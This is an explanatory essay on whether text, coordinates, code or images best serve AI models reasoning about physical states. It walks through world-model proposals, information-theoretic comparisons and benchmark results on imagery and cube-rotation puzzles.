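# Language as a medium for reasoning about the physical world, and what images and other modalities could add

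## The claim that language is a poor medium for some reasoning

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text, and they mostly work through problems by writing more of it. This seems natural enough for law or programming, but some researchers doubt that it suits problems about physical things, such as where objects are, what shape they have and how they will move. In the position paper *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (LAW), Hu and Shu (2023) wrote that putting all the subtle differences between two leaves into words might take a long paragraph, whereas an image could show the leaves with "just a few pixels". Similarly, they wrote that a video shows more easily than a sentence how a fluid of a given thickness will flow around obstacles.

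Hu and Shu measured neither case, and the remark about pixels cannot be literally true, since a picture needs thousands of pixels to show subtle differences between leaves. A weaker version of the point still holds, because someone describing a leaf has to choose which features to mention, while a picture also shows the others, which may turn out to matter.

The paper dates from December 2023, when multimodal models could take in images but could not generate a sequence of images to show a situation changing. Models that draw while reasoning now exist, and the results so far are mixed. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* that drawing helped on some spatial and physical tasks. Yu, Jing and colleagues (2026) found in *Can image generation help visual reasoning?* that drawing lowered average accuracy on nine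 tasks out of ten.

### Two complaints in one paper

Hu and Shu list the inefficiency of language next to its lack of grounding, but these are separate complaints. Language is inefficient for some content, which takes a great many words to express. The lack of grounding comes from how text is produced. People write in a particular situation, with certain things in view and certain intentions, and they leave most of this out because their readers can supply it. A model that learns only to imitate the resulting text never gets the missing part, so it lacks grounding, the connection between words and what someone perceives or does in the world.

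A system could have one defect without the other. A system that had learned from a million hours of video but still had to reason in sentences would have the leaf problem. A system that had only read text might still track objects very well by writing down their coordinates. Hu and Shu also wanted different remedies for the two. For grounding, they wanted models to learn by acting in an environment and by interacting with people and other models. For inefficiency, they wanted models that can generate something other than text.

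The grounding complaint is much older. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) compared a system of pure symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese. *A Paradigm for Situated and Goal-Driven Language Learning* (Gauthier and Mordatch, 2016) imagined an agent that knows its surroundings only through written answers to its questions. The agent asks whether there is a table nearby, is told that there is, and sets down a box of eggs, which slides off and breaks because the table is missing a leg. *Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) described five increasingly broad sources of experience (curated text, the internet, perception, bodily action, and social life) and placed most language research of the time at the second.

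The egg example is relevant to both complaints. The agent could have asked about the legs, but then it should also have asked whether the table was solid or on fire, and nobody can ask every such question in advance.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four models' ratings of about 4,400 words with existing ratings by people. The scales included how exciting a word is and how far one experiences the thing it names by smelling it or by moving one's torso. The models agreed well with people on excitement and similar scales, less well on the senses, and generally least on bodily movement. GPT-4 and Gemini, which had learned from images as well as text, came closer to people on the visual scales than GPT-3.5 and PaLM did, but the two pairs also differ in other ways.

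Those models are old now. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 newer ones on abstract words such as "justice", asking each model to list any properties or situations it associated with the word. The study sorted the answers into kinds and compared the proportions of each kind, word by word, with those in people's answers. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38, while two groups of people correlate at more than 0.9. The models relied heavily on word associations and seldom mentioned emotions or inner states. But when the study asked models to rate words directly on dimensions such as colour or touch, the best came within about 0.1 of the human figure. So models seem to have a good deal of the knowledge but do not use it unprompted in the way people do. Neither study asked a model to predict what a physical object would do, which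 is the kind of prediction that failed in the egg example.

Harnad returns to the subject in *Language writ large*, where he takes it as given that language models have no sensorimotor grounding and asks why they still perform so well. He suggests that very large amounts of human language may contain constraints of their own that make a model's output coherent.

### How the models produce an answer

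A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, x₁ to xₜ₋₁, it computes a probability for every possible next token, P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). The program picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. Each calculation passes through many layers, and the numbers inside those layers are the model's hidden states. These can contain a good deal of information that never appears in the text. Chlapanis and colleagues recount that researchers have recovered the positions of pieces on a game board, and coordinates in space and time, from hidden states alone.

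Training sets the constants in this arithmetic, at first on enormous quantities of general text. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of one particular task. In distillation, a model (or one mode of a model) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another. For the evidence on images, it matters whether a model was tested as released or after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning on suitable examples may enable it to do much more than it does already.

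Hu and Shu also objected to how language models generate text. They thought that a model writing from left to right in a single pass resembles a person answering on intuition. The usual remedy is a chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Each step joins the text from which the model computes the next, so the chain serves as working memory. Their objection has lost much of its force since 2023. Current models, as Wu and colleagues describe them, explore alternatives within the chain and backtrack when one fails. However, the chain is still text, so these changes don't address the objection to language as a medium.

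A vision-language model takes in images as well as text. One part of it converts the image into the numerical format that the language model uses for words, and the model then reasons and answers in text. A unified multimodal model can also generate images. BAGEL and Janus-Pro-7B, two such models that Yu and colleagues tested, each read a picture, draw a new one and answer a question about both. An intermediate image is one that a model generates on the way to its answer, and interleaved reasoning is a chain of thought that alternates such images with written steps. A vision-language model can also do interleaved reasoning if it is joined to a separate image generator and writes instructions for it.

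### World models and the blocks example

Hu and Shu write a world model as a transition probability, T(s′ | s, a), which is the probability that the world will move to state s′ if someone takes action a in state s. In chess the rules fix the result of every move, so a single next state has probability 1. When a glass tips over, many next states are possible, and a useful world model spreads its probability over the likelier ones. Anything that lets a system make such predictions counts as a world model, whether a set of equations, a trained network or a language model with the right instructions.

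Wu and colleagues distinguish a state from descriptions of it. They treat both sentences and pictures as observations, which are different views of one underlying situation, much as two cameras give two views of a room. They say a world model should be able to reconstruct, meaning work out from a few views what another view would show, and simulate, meaning predict what comes after an action. The leaves raise a question about observations, and the running liquid adds one about simulation.

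Blocksworld, an old test problem for planning programs, shows why the state matters. A hand moves blocks one at a time, and it can lift a block only if nothing sits on top. Suppose that a blue block sits on a red one, that an orange block stands beside them on the table, and that the goal is to get red onto orange. A model that writes only its moves may well produce "pick up red, stack red on orange". The plan reads well and is impossible, because blue is in the way. If the model writes down the layout before it starts and again after each move, the obstacle is there in the text when it chooses the next one:

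| Move | Layout after the move |
|---|---|
| (start) | Blue on red; red and orange on the table; hand empty |
| Unstack blue from red | Hand holds blue; red and orange clear on the table |
| Put blue on the table | All three clear on the table; hand empty |
| Pick up red | Hand holds red; blue and orange clear on the table |
| Stack red on orange | Red on orange; blue on the table; hand empty |

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) built a method on this idea in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*. The method is the main worked example in the LAW paper. One language model, given separate instructions for each task, proposed moves and predicted what each move would change, and the method then updated the written layout. A search procedure explored different sequences of moves and scored them, partly by how many of the goal's conditions the predicted layout met. When LLaMA-33B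 wrote only moves, it solved 17% of two-move problems, 2% of four-move problems and no six-move problems. With the full method it solved 100%, 88% and 42%, respectively. These scores come from an old model, and they do not isolate the benefit of writing the layout, since the method also let the model back out of bad plans and try others.

The example is also weak evidence against language, because the states that Hao and colleagues added were sentences. The model had lacked a record of the state, and words could supply it because a few short clauses completely describe the layout of a handful of blocks. The same approach is used for other problems that are easy to describe in words. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, describes web-browsing agents that propose several actions, write a summary of the situation each would lead to, score the summaries and only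 then act. Leaves and liquids are harder to describe, and we can learn little about them from the blocks example.

### Agent models

An agent model represents how a person or machine decides what to do. Hu and Shu's version has a goal (with a reward for getting closer to it), a belief about the current state, a world model, and planning, which simulates possible actions to find ones that should reach the goal. In their example, a robot told to fetch a cup has the goal of finding it quickly. Its belief is a guess about where the cup might be, since the robot cannot see into every cupboard. Its world model covers which routes are short and what would block them.

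Belief and world model belong in the definition because both can be wrong. A person who throws a basketball may expect it to land somewhere other than where it does. To predict what that person will do next, an observer needs to know both the expected landing place and the actual one. An agent model can describe the system's own decisions or those of another agent, and in the second case it has to track both the real state and what the other agent believes it to be. If words record physical states badly, they should record other people's beliefs about those states badly too. Hu and Shu leave that step implicit, but it links the leaves to their hopes for better social reasoning.

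### What Hu and Shu proposed

Their framework structures reasoning around a world model and an agent model, and uses the language model to run them. Because language has "only a limited capacity" to describe a state and how it changes, the underlying model should also be able to generate images or video. They pointed to video generators that predict the next frames from an action command and can show details of a movement that a purely verbal world model cannot.

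Hu and Shu proposed a world model with several levels, which uses abstract states, such as a graph of objects and their relations, for high-level plans, and pixels or other raw sensory data for fine motion. They did not want models to reason in video throughout, because it is hard to train a video generator to stay accurate over long stretches and in unfamiliar scenes, and simulating every frame is wasteful when the question is only what to do next. A robot planning to open a cupboard, take out a cup and bring it over needs to know that the cup is in the cupboard and that the door is shut, but the angle of the cup's handle matters only when the robot grasps it. This proposal is more modest than the leaf example suggests. Later work agrees with them at least about computation. *World Models* (2026), another survey, rates predictions in language as needing far less computation than predictions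 in pixels and as well suited to long high-level plans, though it adds that a language model's errors build up as the simulation gets longer.

Hu and Shu were also unsure whether their system needed symbols at all. They allowed that a single continuous hidden space might serve for the whole world model, but could not tell whether it would capture causes and effects as well as language seems to. *Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which Hu co-wrote, favoured mixing continuous and discrete representations at several levels. A team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence then built a system along these lines, described in *PAN* (2025). An encoder turns a short stretch of video into a hidden state, a network adapted from a language model predicts the next hidden state from an action given in plain words, and a decoder renders the prediction as video.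 Training compares the rendered video with what really happened, which pushes the hidden state to keep whatever details the picture will need.

### Where the disagreement lies now

Wu and colleagues write a chain of thought as a series of pairs, (r₁, o₁), (r₂, o₂) and so on, where r is a reasoning step and o is an observation of the world at that step. One view is that o should be text, as long as coordinates and code count as text. Another, which Wu and colleagues defend as the "visual superiority hypothesis", is that o should be an image when the problem is physical. A third is that the model should keep the state in its hidden representations, without writing or drawing it. *LatentUM* (2026), for instance, presents a unified model that predicts future visual states in a hidden space, without turning them into pixels and reading them back in. Experiments can help answer the questions on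 which these views differ, including how much of a physical state words can record and whether a model loses what it saw when it describes a scene. They can also test whether generated images improve a model's answers and, if so, whether the gain comes from drawing or from having trained on images. A further question is whether richer states help a model plan or predict what other agents will do.

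## How much of a physical state words can record

For a simple scene, one can measure in bits how much a description leaves out. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Six such answers pick out one square of a chessboard, because each answer halves the remaining squares and 2⁶ = 64. In general, picking one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits.

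Hao and colleagues' planning problems were very small by this measure. If all that matters is which block sits on which, three blocks have 13 arrangements, and naming one takes less than 4 bits. Ten blocks have about 59 million arrangements, but naming one still takes only 26 bits. Real blocks also have positions, which take many more bits to record.

### Ten blocks on a table

Suppose that ten blocks of different colours lie on a square table one metre wide, and someone wants to record where each block is to the nearest millimetre. A block has 1,000 possible positions from left to right and 1,000 from front to back. That makes a million in all, or log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9 bits, and ten blocks need about 199 bits. (Two blocks cannot occupy the same spot, but for blocks 5 cm wide the correction comes to less than one bit.)

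Suppose a speaker describes the table with phrases like "left of" and "in front of". At most, these phrases can give the full order of the blocks from left to right and from front to back. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders in each direction, so the two orders together fix at most 2 log₂(10!) ≈ 44 bits. Roughly 155 bits are missing, so about 10⁴⁷ different layouts would fit the description.

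Adding "near" or "touching" doesn't help the speaker much. *Language and Space*, a set of university lecture slides, puts the number of English spatial prepositions at around 80, so one preposition carries at most about 6.3 bits. Ten blocks form 45 pairs, and one preposition for each pair would carry at most about 284 bits. The actual total is lower because many of the statements are redundant. If red is left of blue and blue is left of green, then red must be left of green. Prepositions also can't specify a position to the millimetre, however many the speaker uses. Landau and Jackendoff (1993), in *“What” and “where” in spatial language and spatial cognition*, described the relations that prepositions express as "nonmetric and relatively coarse", with containment and contact as examples. They thought that an object's name conveys a detailed shape, but that when we use the object to say where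 something else is, language represents little more than its main axes.

The speaker can also use numbers, which preserve the layout that ordinary description loses. Twenty coordinates of three digits each (000 to 999), two per block, record the whole layout. Sixty digits at log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits each come to 199 bits, so no digit is wasted. If the blocks may also sit at an angle, two more digits per block give the angle to the nearest degree, since a square block looks the same after a quarter turn.

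Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, explain why ordinary words are so short and so lossy. They describe a word as an index into a codebook, a set of meanings that speaker and listener both hold. Most of the content is in the codebook rather than the message, so "car" can take a few bytes where a photograph takes a few hundred thousand. Codebooks also differ from person to person. Xie and Alanwar cite a study that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, who each assumed that everyone else shared their own. Coordinates on a tabletop need a codebook too, but it contains only an agreed corner to measure from, a unit and an order for the two numbers, which anyone can write down.

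The same paper mentions image compressors that store a caption and a little extra data, and use a generator to redraw the rest. These can produce a realistic image from 0.003 bits per pixel, or about 3,000 bits for a million-pixel image, but the image may not be accurate. If the caption mentioned ten blocks on a table but not their positions, the generator could draw a convincing table with every block in the wrong place, so the positions would have to come from the extra data.

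### An irregular outline

The blocks are an easy case for text because a few numbers per object are enough. Hu and Shu's leaf is harder. Tracing its outline with 500 points on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 takes 3,000 digits, or about 10,000 bits, before any compression, because each point needs two three-digit coordinates. Neighbouring points lie close together, so recording each point as a step from the last one, with two digits for each direction, would cut the list to about 2,000 digits. Better coding would cut it further. But while three numbers describe a circle however finely one traces it, an irregular leaf has no formula to replace the list. The outline also leaves out the veins, the colours and the way the leaf curls.

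A shared name can make a description much shorter. In one experiment that Xie and Alanwar recount, people repeatedly described the same abstract figure to a partner, and they shortened a long phrase about a skater with both arms stretched out in front to "the ice skater". A model that has to record a leaf nobody has seen before has no shared name for it.

The length of a text also limits how much it can record. In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) point out that N tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens carry at most N log₂ V bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000, that is 16.6 bits per token. Ordinary prose carries much less, because grammar and sense rule out most possible next tokens. They call written reasoning a lossy compression of the thinking behind it, but their limit rises with N, so a long enough text can record any state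 that can be measured to a finite precision.

The length of a written description depends on the scene. A model may put up to three digits in a token or use a separate token for each digit. The table below leaves out separators and block names. OpenAI's *image cost calculator* lists 1,229 tokens for reading a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image, and Google's *Media resolution* page lists a default of 1,120 tokens per image for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4.

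| | Ten blocks | Leaf outline |
|---|---|---|
| Bits before compression | 199 | about 10,000 |
| Digits | 60 | 3,000 |
| Fewest possible tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000 | 12 | 600 |
| Tokens for the digits alone | 20 to 60 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Tokens to read one image at OpenAI's rate | 1,229 | 1,229 |

A picture of the blocks takes at least twenty times as many tokens as their coordinates, while a picture of the leaf takes about as many as its written outline and also shows the veins. Hu and Shu were right about the leaf, but the picture's advantage is much smaller than "a few pixels" suggests. These counts are for reading an image, and drawing one takes extra tokens. The 16.6-bit limit does not apply to image tokens, because each is a list of numbers computed from a patch of the picture, not an entry in a fixed vocabulary.

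Longer descriptions also take people longer to say. Xie and Alanwar cite a study in which speech conveyed about 39 bits per second in all 17 languages measured. At that rate, describing the blocks would take about five seconds and describing the leaf outline more than four minutes. Xie and Alanwar attribute this rate to the slowness of deliberate human thought, and they see no reason for two machines to keep to it.

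### What an image leaves out and what it adds

Images lose information too, because anything smaller than a pixel tends to disappear. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude models use one token for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels, and images that exceed a token limit are shrunk. The limit is 1,568 tokens for some models and 4,784 for others. Under the lower limit, the largest square image is 39 patches wide, or 1,092 pixels. At that size, a picture of the whole table has slightly more than one pixel per millimetre, which is just about enough to show the layout. In a picture of a floor four metres wide, each pixel covers nearly 4 mm.

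Greater precision adds little to a text description but greatly enlarges an image. To record the blocks to a tenth of a millimetre, the coordinate list needs 20 more digits. An image with one pixel for each tenth of a millimetre would be 10,000 pixels wide and take about 128,000 tokens, far above either limit. This comparison somewhat overstates the resolution an image needs, because a block's edge crosses many pixels, and their shading often makes it possible to locate the edge to within a fraction of a pixel.

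An image also records the grain of the wood, the shadows and the colour of the wall behind. A writer who knows the question in advance can leave these out, so having to choose what to describe, a weakness in the case of the table with the missing leg, becomes an advantage. The extra detail in an image can also measurably worsen a model's predictions. *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space* (2026) placed intermediate images in written chains of thought and measured how well a model predicted the text that followed. A small number of images could help, but predictions could get worse as the number grew. Background regions irrelevant to the current step added further interference, even when the useful part of the picture stayed the same.

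### The same information, but harder to use

In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Larkin and Simon (1987) distinguished how much information a representation contains from how easy that information is to use. They called two representations informationally equivalent if a reader can infer everything in each from the other. The two are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any conclusion that follows quickly and easily from one also follows quickly and easily from the other.

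The coordinate list and an accurate diagram of the table contain the same information, at least down to the size of a pixel, but finding which block touches the red one takes more steps with the list. Suppose the blocks are 50 mm wide and sit square to the table's edges, and the coordinates give their centres. Two blocks touch if their centres are exactly 50 mm apart in one direction and no more than 50 mm apart in the other. Red is at (412, 305). Blue is at (462, 318), which is 50 mm away in one direction and 13 mm in the other, so it touches red. Green is at (405, 371), which is 7 mm and 66 mm away, so there is a gap of 16 mm. Being sure of the answer requires checking the other seven blocks too, for a total of 18 subtractions. With the diagram, one finds the red block and looks at what is next to it.

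Larkin and Simon explained the difference by how each representation organises its contents. Related facts may be far apart in a list, while a diagram groups information by location, so whatever is at or near a spot can be found together. They illustrated this with a physics problem involving three pulleys, two weights and some ropes. Both versions needed the same seven inferences. A simple procedure that read down the list of facts had to examine 138 items to make them, while with the diagram there were never more than two neighbouring places to look next. Drawing can also bring out features that are only implicit in numbers. Smooth curves and maxima are easy to recognise in plotted points but hard to recognise in a table of coordinates, and a leaf's toothed edge is surely also easier to recognise in a drawing than in coordinates.

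The 138 comes from a program's rules, not from watching people solve the problem, and it assumes that moving attention to a neighbouring place takes almost no effort. A language model can draw on all the earlier tokens at each step instead of reading down a list, so a diagram may reduce searching less for it. Larkin and Simon also insisted that a diagram helps only readers who know how to use it, and a model may not. Text can also have the advantage. If blue were 1 mm away from red, the gap in Claude's version of the picture would be about one pixel wide and easy to miss, while the subtraction would give 51 instead of 50.

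### What the next step needs to know

A reasoner seldom needs the whole state at once. Wu and colleagues turned this into a bound. Here r and o are again reasoning steps and observations, and s stands for the true states. Let I(X; Y) be the mutual information of X and Y, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Then

I(o₁…oᵢ₋₁ ; rᵢ | o₀, r₀…rᵢ₋₁) ≤ min{ I(o₁…oᵢ₋₁ ; s₁…sᵢ₋₁), I(rᵢ ; s₀…sᵢ₋₁, r₀…rᵢ₋₁) }

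The left side is how much the recorded observations add to the choice of the next step when the reasoner already has the question, the starting observation and its own earlier steps. The first term in the brackets is how much the observations reveal about the true states, and the second is how much the next step depends on those states and on the reasoning so far. An explicit record can never add more than the smaller of the two.

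If the next step is to name the only block that touches the red one, there are nine candidates, so the step depends on at most log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits. A 199-bit list of coordinates can contribute no more than that, and neither can a photograph with millions of bits. Wu and colleagues also show that a model's error in its final answer is at most the sum of its errors in reasoning and in predicting observations, so the extra detail may do harm by giving the model more to get wrong. If the next step were to send a gripper to the red block, it would depend on about 20 bits, and a description that lacked them would be useless for that step.

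The bound is only an upper limit, and it depends on how many bits a description contains, not on which facts they record. The two orders of the blocks contain 44 bits, well over 3.2, so the bound for the question of which block touches red is the same as with full coordinates. Yet the orders rarely determine the answer. Judging a description therefore requires checking whether it contains the particular facts that the step uses.

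Researchers also disagree about how much detail a reasoning step uses. People with aphantasia, who cannot call up mental images at will, often do as well as others at rotating objects in their heads. Some researchers conclude that spatial reasoning can use an abstract layout without any picture. Luo, Gao and Deng (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation vs. Rendering Dichotomy*, argue instead that people with aphantasia use fine detail but do not experience it as an image. They infer that AI models will need fine detail too. Their evidence is mostly neurological and includes 12 people who lost their imagery through brain injury. The damage involved regions connected to an area that supports visual imagery, and left the prefrontal cortex largely intact. This is compatible with their account, but it doesn't show how much detail a rotation requires.

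Wu and colleagues also conclude from the bound that recording later states adds zero bits if the starting observation fixes the state and every action has only one possible result. The blocks meet both conditions, so anyone with the starting coordinates and an exact list of moves can work out every later layout. Writing the layouts down can still help, because mutual information takes no account of the effort needed to work them out. One would advise a person to write them down, and doing so was part of Hao and colleagues' method. Wu and colleagues attach the condition that the model has enough data and capacity.

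*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure that does take account of effort. It is how much X improves predictions of Y when the predictor must come from a limited family, such as networks of a certain kind. If the family includes every possible function, the measure equals ordinary mutual information. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) gives the example of encrypting a text, which leaves its mutual information with a label unchanged, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but greatly reduces the information usable by a model that cannot. Computation can also create usable information, although it cannot increase mutual information. The 18 subtractions add no new facts to the coordinates, but a model that writes them out may find an answer it could not have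 read off the original list. The measure comes close to a formal version of computational equivalence.

Models can have a complete description in text and still fail to answer questions about it. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) gave current models the exact structure of a diagram as text, without the image, and asked them to count things in it. In eleven of twelve set-ups, the models counted the diagram's separate pieces perfectly. They found it much harder to count paths, which takes far more computation. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 38% of the path questions right on a low thinking setting, which limits how much it reasons before answering, and 70% on a high one. The text contained everything necessary both times, so the model did worse on the low setting because it did too little computation. The result does not show that a picture would have made the counting easier.

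### Three separate claims

Text can record anything a model can measure, because more digits always add precision. If calling language inefficient means that text cannot hold some facts about a scene, the claim is therefore false for measurable facts. In practice, text may still lose such facts if models fail to write down what they see or write down the wrong numbers. Comparing a model's answers from an image with its answers from its own description of that image can show whether this happens.

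It could also mean that text takes too many tokens, which is plausible for describing leaves but wrong for describing blocks. A fair test has to give text and images the same token budget, including the tokens each image uses.

The complaint could also be that text is too hard to compute with, even when it is complete and short. Testing this requires changing only the form of the information. If a model got the touching-block question wrong from coordinates but right from an equally precise picture, that would be evidence for the claim. The picture's advantage would be small, though, if the model could also get the answer by writing a four-line program to do the subtractions.

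## The case for reasoning in text, coordinates and code

Text includes numbers, grids and programs as well as ordinary sentences, so the case for reasoning in text doesn't depend on sentences describing shapes well. Sixty digits were enough to record the layout of ten blocks, which phrases like "left of" leave almost entirely unspecified. The strongest version of this view is that a model can write down a state exactly, calculate with it, and call a program when the calculation is long or it needs a picture.

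A 1989 psychology experiment by Finke, Pinker and Farah asked people to imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left, and attach a capital J to its bottom centre. The result looks like an umbrella. Many people would see this by picturing the letters, but coordinates also work. Suppose the D's straight stroke runs from (0, 0) up to (0, 2) and its curve bulges out to (1, 1). A quarter turn to the left moves every point (x, y) to (−y, x). The stroke then lies flat from (0, 0) to (−2, 0), and the top of the curve is at (−1, 1), directly above the middle of the stroke. The J hangs from (−1, 0) with its hook at the lower end. The figure is a dome with a flat underside and a hooked stick below its centre, and a model that has read enough about umbrellas could recognise one from that description.

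This method is even better suited to deciding whether two stacks of cubes are the same stack seen from different sides, a standard test of spatial ability. Three whole numbers give the position of each cube, and a quarter turn about the vertical axis moves (x, y, z) to (−y, x, z). A stack can rest on any of six sides and face any of four ways on each, so there are only 24 orientations to try. A program can turn the first stack into each orientation, slide it so that its smallest coordinates are zero, and check whether its list of cubes matches the second stack's. If none matches, no rotation will turn one stack into the other. People make mistakes when they rotate the stacks mentally, but the program won't if its coordinates are right.

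Mazes and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban fit on a grid of characters, so text suffices for them too. Hu and Shu's leaf is harder, since its outline took about 3,000 digits, but a model that can run code doesn't have to read or write those digits. The program stores the outline, and the model writes a short instruction to turn it by 30 degrees or measure its width. Similarly, a simulator could track millions of small parcels of a liquid while the model reads only the level in the glass. The program then holds the state of the world, and the text consists of commands and results. This largely answers the objection that text takes too many tokens. But someone or something still has to enter the leaf's outline into the program, and a model that has only a photograph must measure the photograph first.

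### Imagery puzzles posed in words

McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, tested whether language models could solve puzzles like the umbrella. They took 12 from the 1989 experiment and wrote 48 new ones, with two to four steps each. One new puzzle starts with two lowercase o's pressed together, then adds a third o on top and a v underneath. The finished shape might be balloons, a bouquet or an ice cream. The models received each puzzle as text and answered in text. For comparison, 100 people each listened to recordings of 15 puzzles, which they could replay, and had to solve them without drawing.

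Since several answers can be reasonable, McCarty and Morales recruited 376 other people to rate how well each answer described a drawing of the intended figure, from 1 ("Not at all") to 5 ("Completely"). These raters gave high marks to over-literal answers, such as "bd" for a b pressed against a d, so McCarty and Morales also rated every answer. The final score averages the two ratings, so half of it comes from people who knew the intended answer.

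| | Mean score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, generating an image at each step | 2.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and o3-Pro clearly beat the people. The lead of o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, is less certain. Its p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real one) is 0.0067, above the threshold of 0.0028 that McCarty and Morales had set to allow for 18 comparisons. They still count o3 among the models that beat the people.

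GPT-5's mean rose from 2.04 to 2.53, 2.97 and 3.35 as McCarty and Morales raised its reasoning setting. One would expect this if the written steps were causing the improvement. The comparison with people is a little unfair, because the models could use their chain of thought as scratch paper and the people had none. Anyone who favours reasoning in text would reply that being able to write things down is the advantage they have in mind.

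Memorization is unlikely to explain the scores. The 12 old puzzles may well have been in the models' training data, but no model solved all of them, and the other 48 were new. In one of the new puzzles, an S, a C, a horizontal line and a D form a computer mouse.

McCarty and Morales also asked some models to generate an image at the first step and modify it at each later one. With GPT-image-1 as its image generator, o3's score fell from 3.13 to 2.77, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well with images as without. The generators were bad at combining parts into a correct whole, which McCarty and Morales suspect is why the images didn't help. The generators date from spring 2025, so this is weak evidence about whether better ones would help.

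### Are mental images like pictures or like sentences?

Psychologists care about the umbrella puzzle because of a long argument about what a mental image is. Stephen Kosslyn held that it resembles a picture and is closely related to seeing. Zenon Pylyshyn held that people think by manipulating symbols, so what feels like a picture is closer to a set of sentences. Some of the best-known evidence for pictures came from Shepard and Metzler, who found in 1971 that the time people need to judge whether two objects are the same rises linearly with the angle between them, as if they were turning a picture at a steady speed. The umbrella puzzle seemed to support pictures too. A person who is told about a D and a J has to discover the umbrella, and it was hard to see how they could do that without inspecting some kind of picture. In 2015 Pearson and Kosslyn published a paper about "ending the imagery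 debate", which argued that most people's mental images are picture-like.

This is less clear than it seems, because people with aphantasia, 1–4% of the population, also do well at such tasks. McCarty and Morales report that they tend to say they use words. In the umbrella study, one of the 100 participants had the lowest possible score on a questionnaire about the vividness of mental images, and came fifth. Of the seven people with the most vivid images, four finished 77th or lower. Across all participants, vividness did not correlate significantly with performance (r = −0.17).

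A single person with aphantasia proves little, and there are other explanations for the wider pattern. People with aphantasia may form images without being aware of them, a proposal that Morales has helped to develop and that resembles Luo, Gao and Deng's argument about unnoticed detail. Or they may lack only the imagery of objects, with its colours and textures, and keep a sense of where things are. The umbrella puzzle mostly requires this spatial sense, and coordinates record positions well. The result might have been very different for a puzzle about whether two leaves came from the same tree.

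A model's success can't decide which theory is right about people. It does show that a system can solve these puzzles with only text as input and output, so solving them doesn't prove that the solver used a picture. How the model solves them is harder to establish. McCarty and Morales considered that a model might reason in symbols learned from text alone, reason in symbols shaped by training on images, or manipulate something like a picture internally. They doubted the last because it would require composing images correctly, which models did badly. Their only comparison that bears on training with images was between Qwen 3, a text model, and Qwen 3 VL, which also takes in images. Qwen 3 VL scored 1.99 against 1.58 for Qwen 3, but the difference was not statistically significant and both did badly.

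### A tool that turns the object

If a program can hold the state, giving a model a program that stores and rotates objects should help it solve rotation problems. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (Hayashi and Hirata, 2026) tested this on 40 problems about stacks of cubes. Each problem shows one stack and three others, and asks which of the three cannot be a rotation of the first. Guessing would get about a third right. An earlier study found that people get about 79% right. In the 2026 tests, GPT-5.2 got 50% without help.

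Hayashi and Hirata connected GPT-5.2 to a program that stored a 3D model of every stack. The model could write commands such as "left:30", which turned the stack 30 degrees to the left from the current view, and the program sent back a picture of the result. The model had to use the program for at least five rounds because it otherwise tended to answer at once. There were only 40 problems, and over ten runs it got between 20 and 25 of them right (50% to 62.5%), compared with 20 without the tool. The newer GPT-5.4 did slightly worse, at 45% to 52% over three runs.

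Two variations help explain the result. In one, the model could ask for views from all around an object, so it only had to find a matching picture, but it still scored just 52.5%. In the other, it could reset each stack to a standard position, and it scored between 85% and 97.5%, depending on the instructions. But the reset reveals most of the answer, because Hayashi and Hirata had built all the stacks in the same coordinate system. Matching stacks therefore always ended up in the same pose, and the model only had to notice which picture looked different.

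They think the model failed because it cannot read depth or movement from pictures well enough to steer the tool, and cannot predict what the next picture will show. In their view, keeping track of the 3D object was not the main problem, because the program did this perfectly and the model still failed. When they gave GPT-5.2 two pictures of an object turned by 15 degrees, it named the direction correctly in one case out of six. When the object had turned down, it answered "up" and explained that the top was visible. They also describe the model falling back on words: it would write that a stack looked like a two-by-two plate with a foot, and then reason about the plate and the foot without checking them against the pictures.

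Six cases is a small sample, but a larger test gave similar results. Hayashi and Hirata asked the model to rotate an object until it matched a picture taken from another angle, and it succeeded in 14 of 80 cases. VGGT, a smaller network trained to work out camera positions from pictures, found the right rotation in 41. Because VGGT and language models are both transformers, Hayashi and Hirata attribute the weaker performance of general models to their training rather than their architecture.

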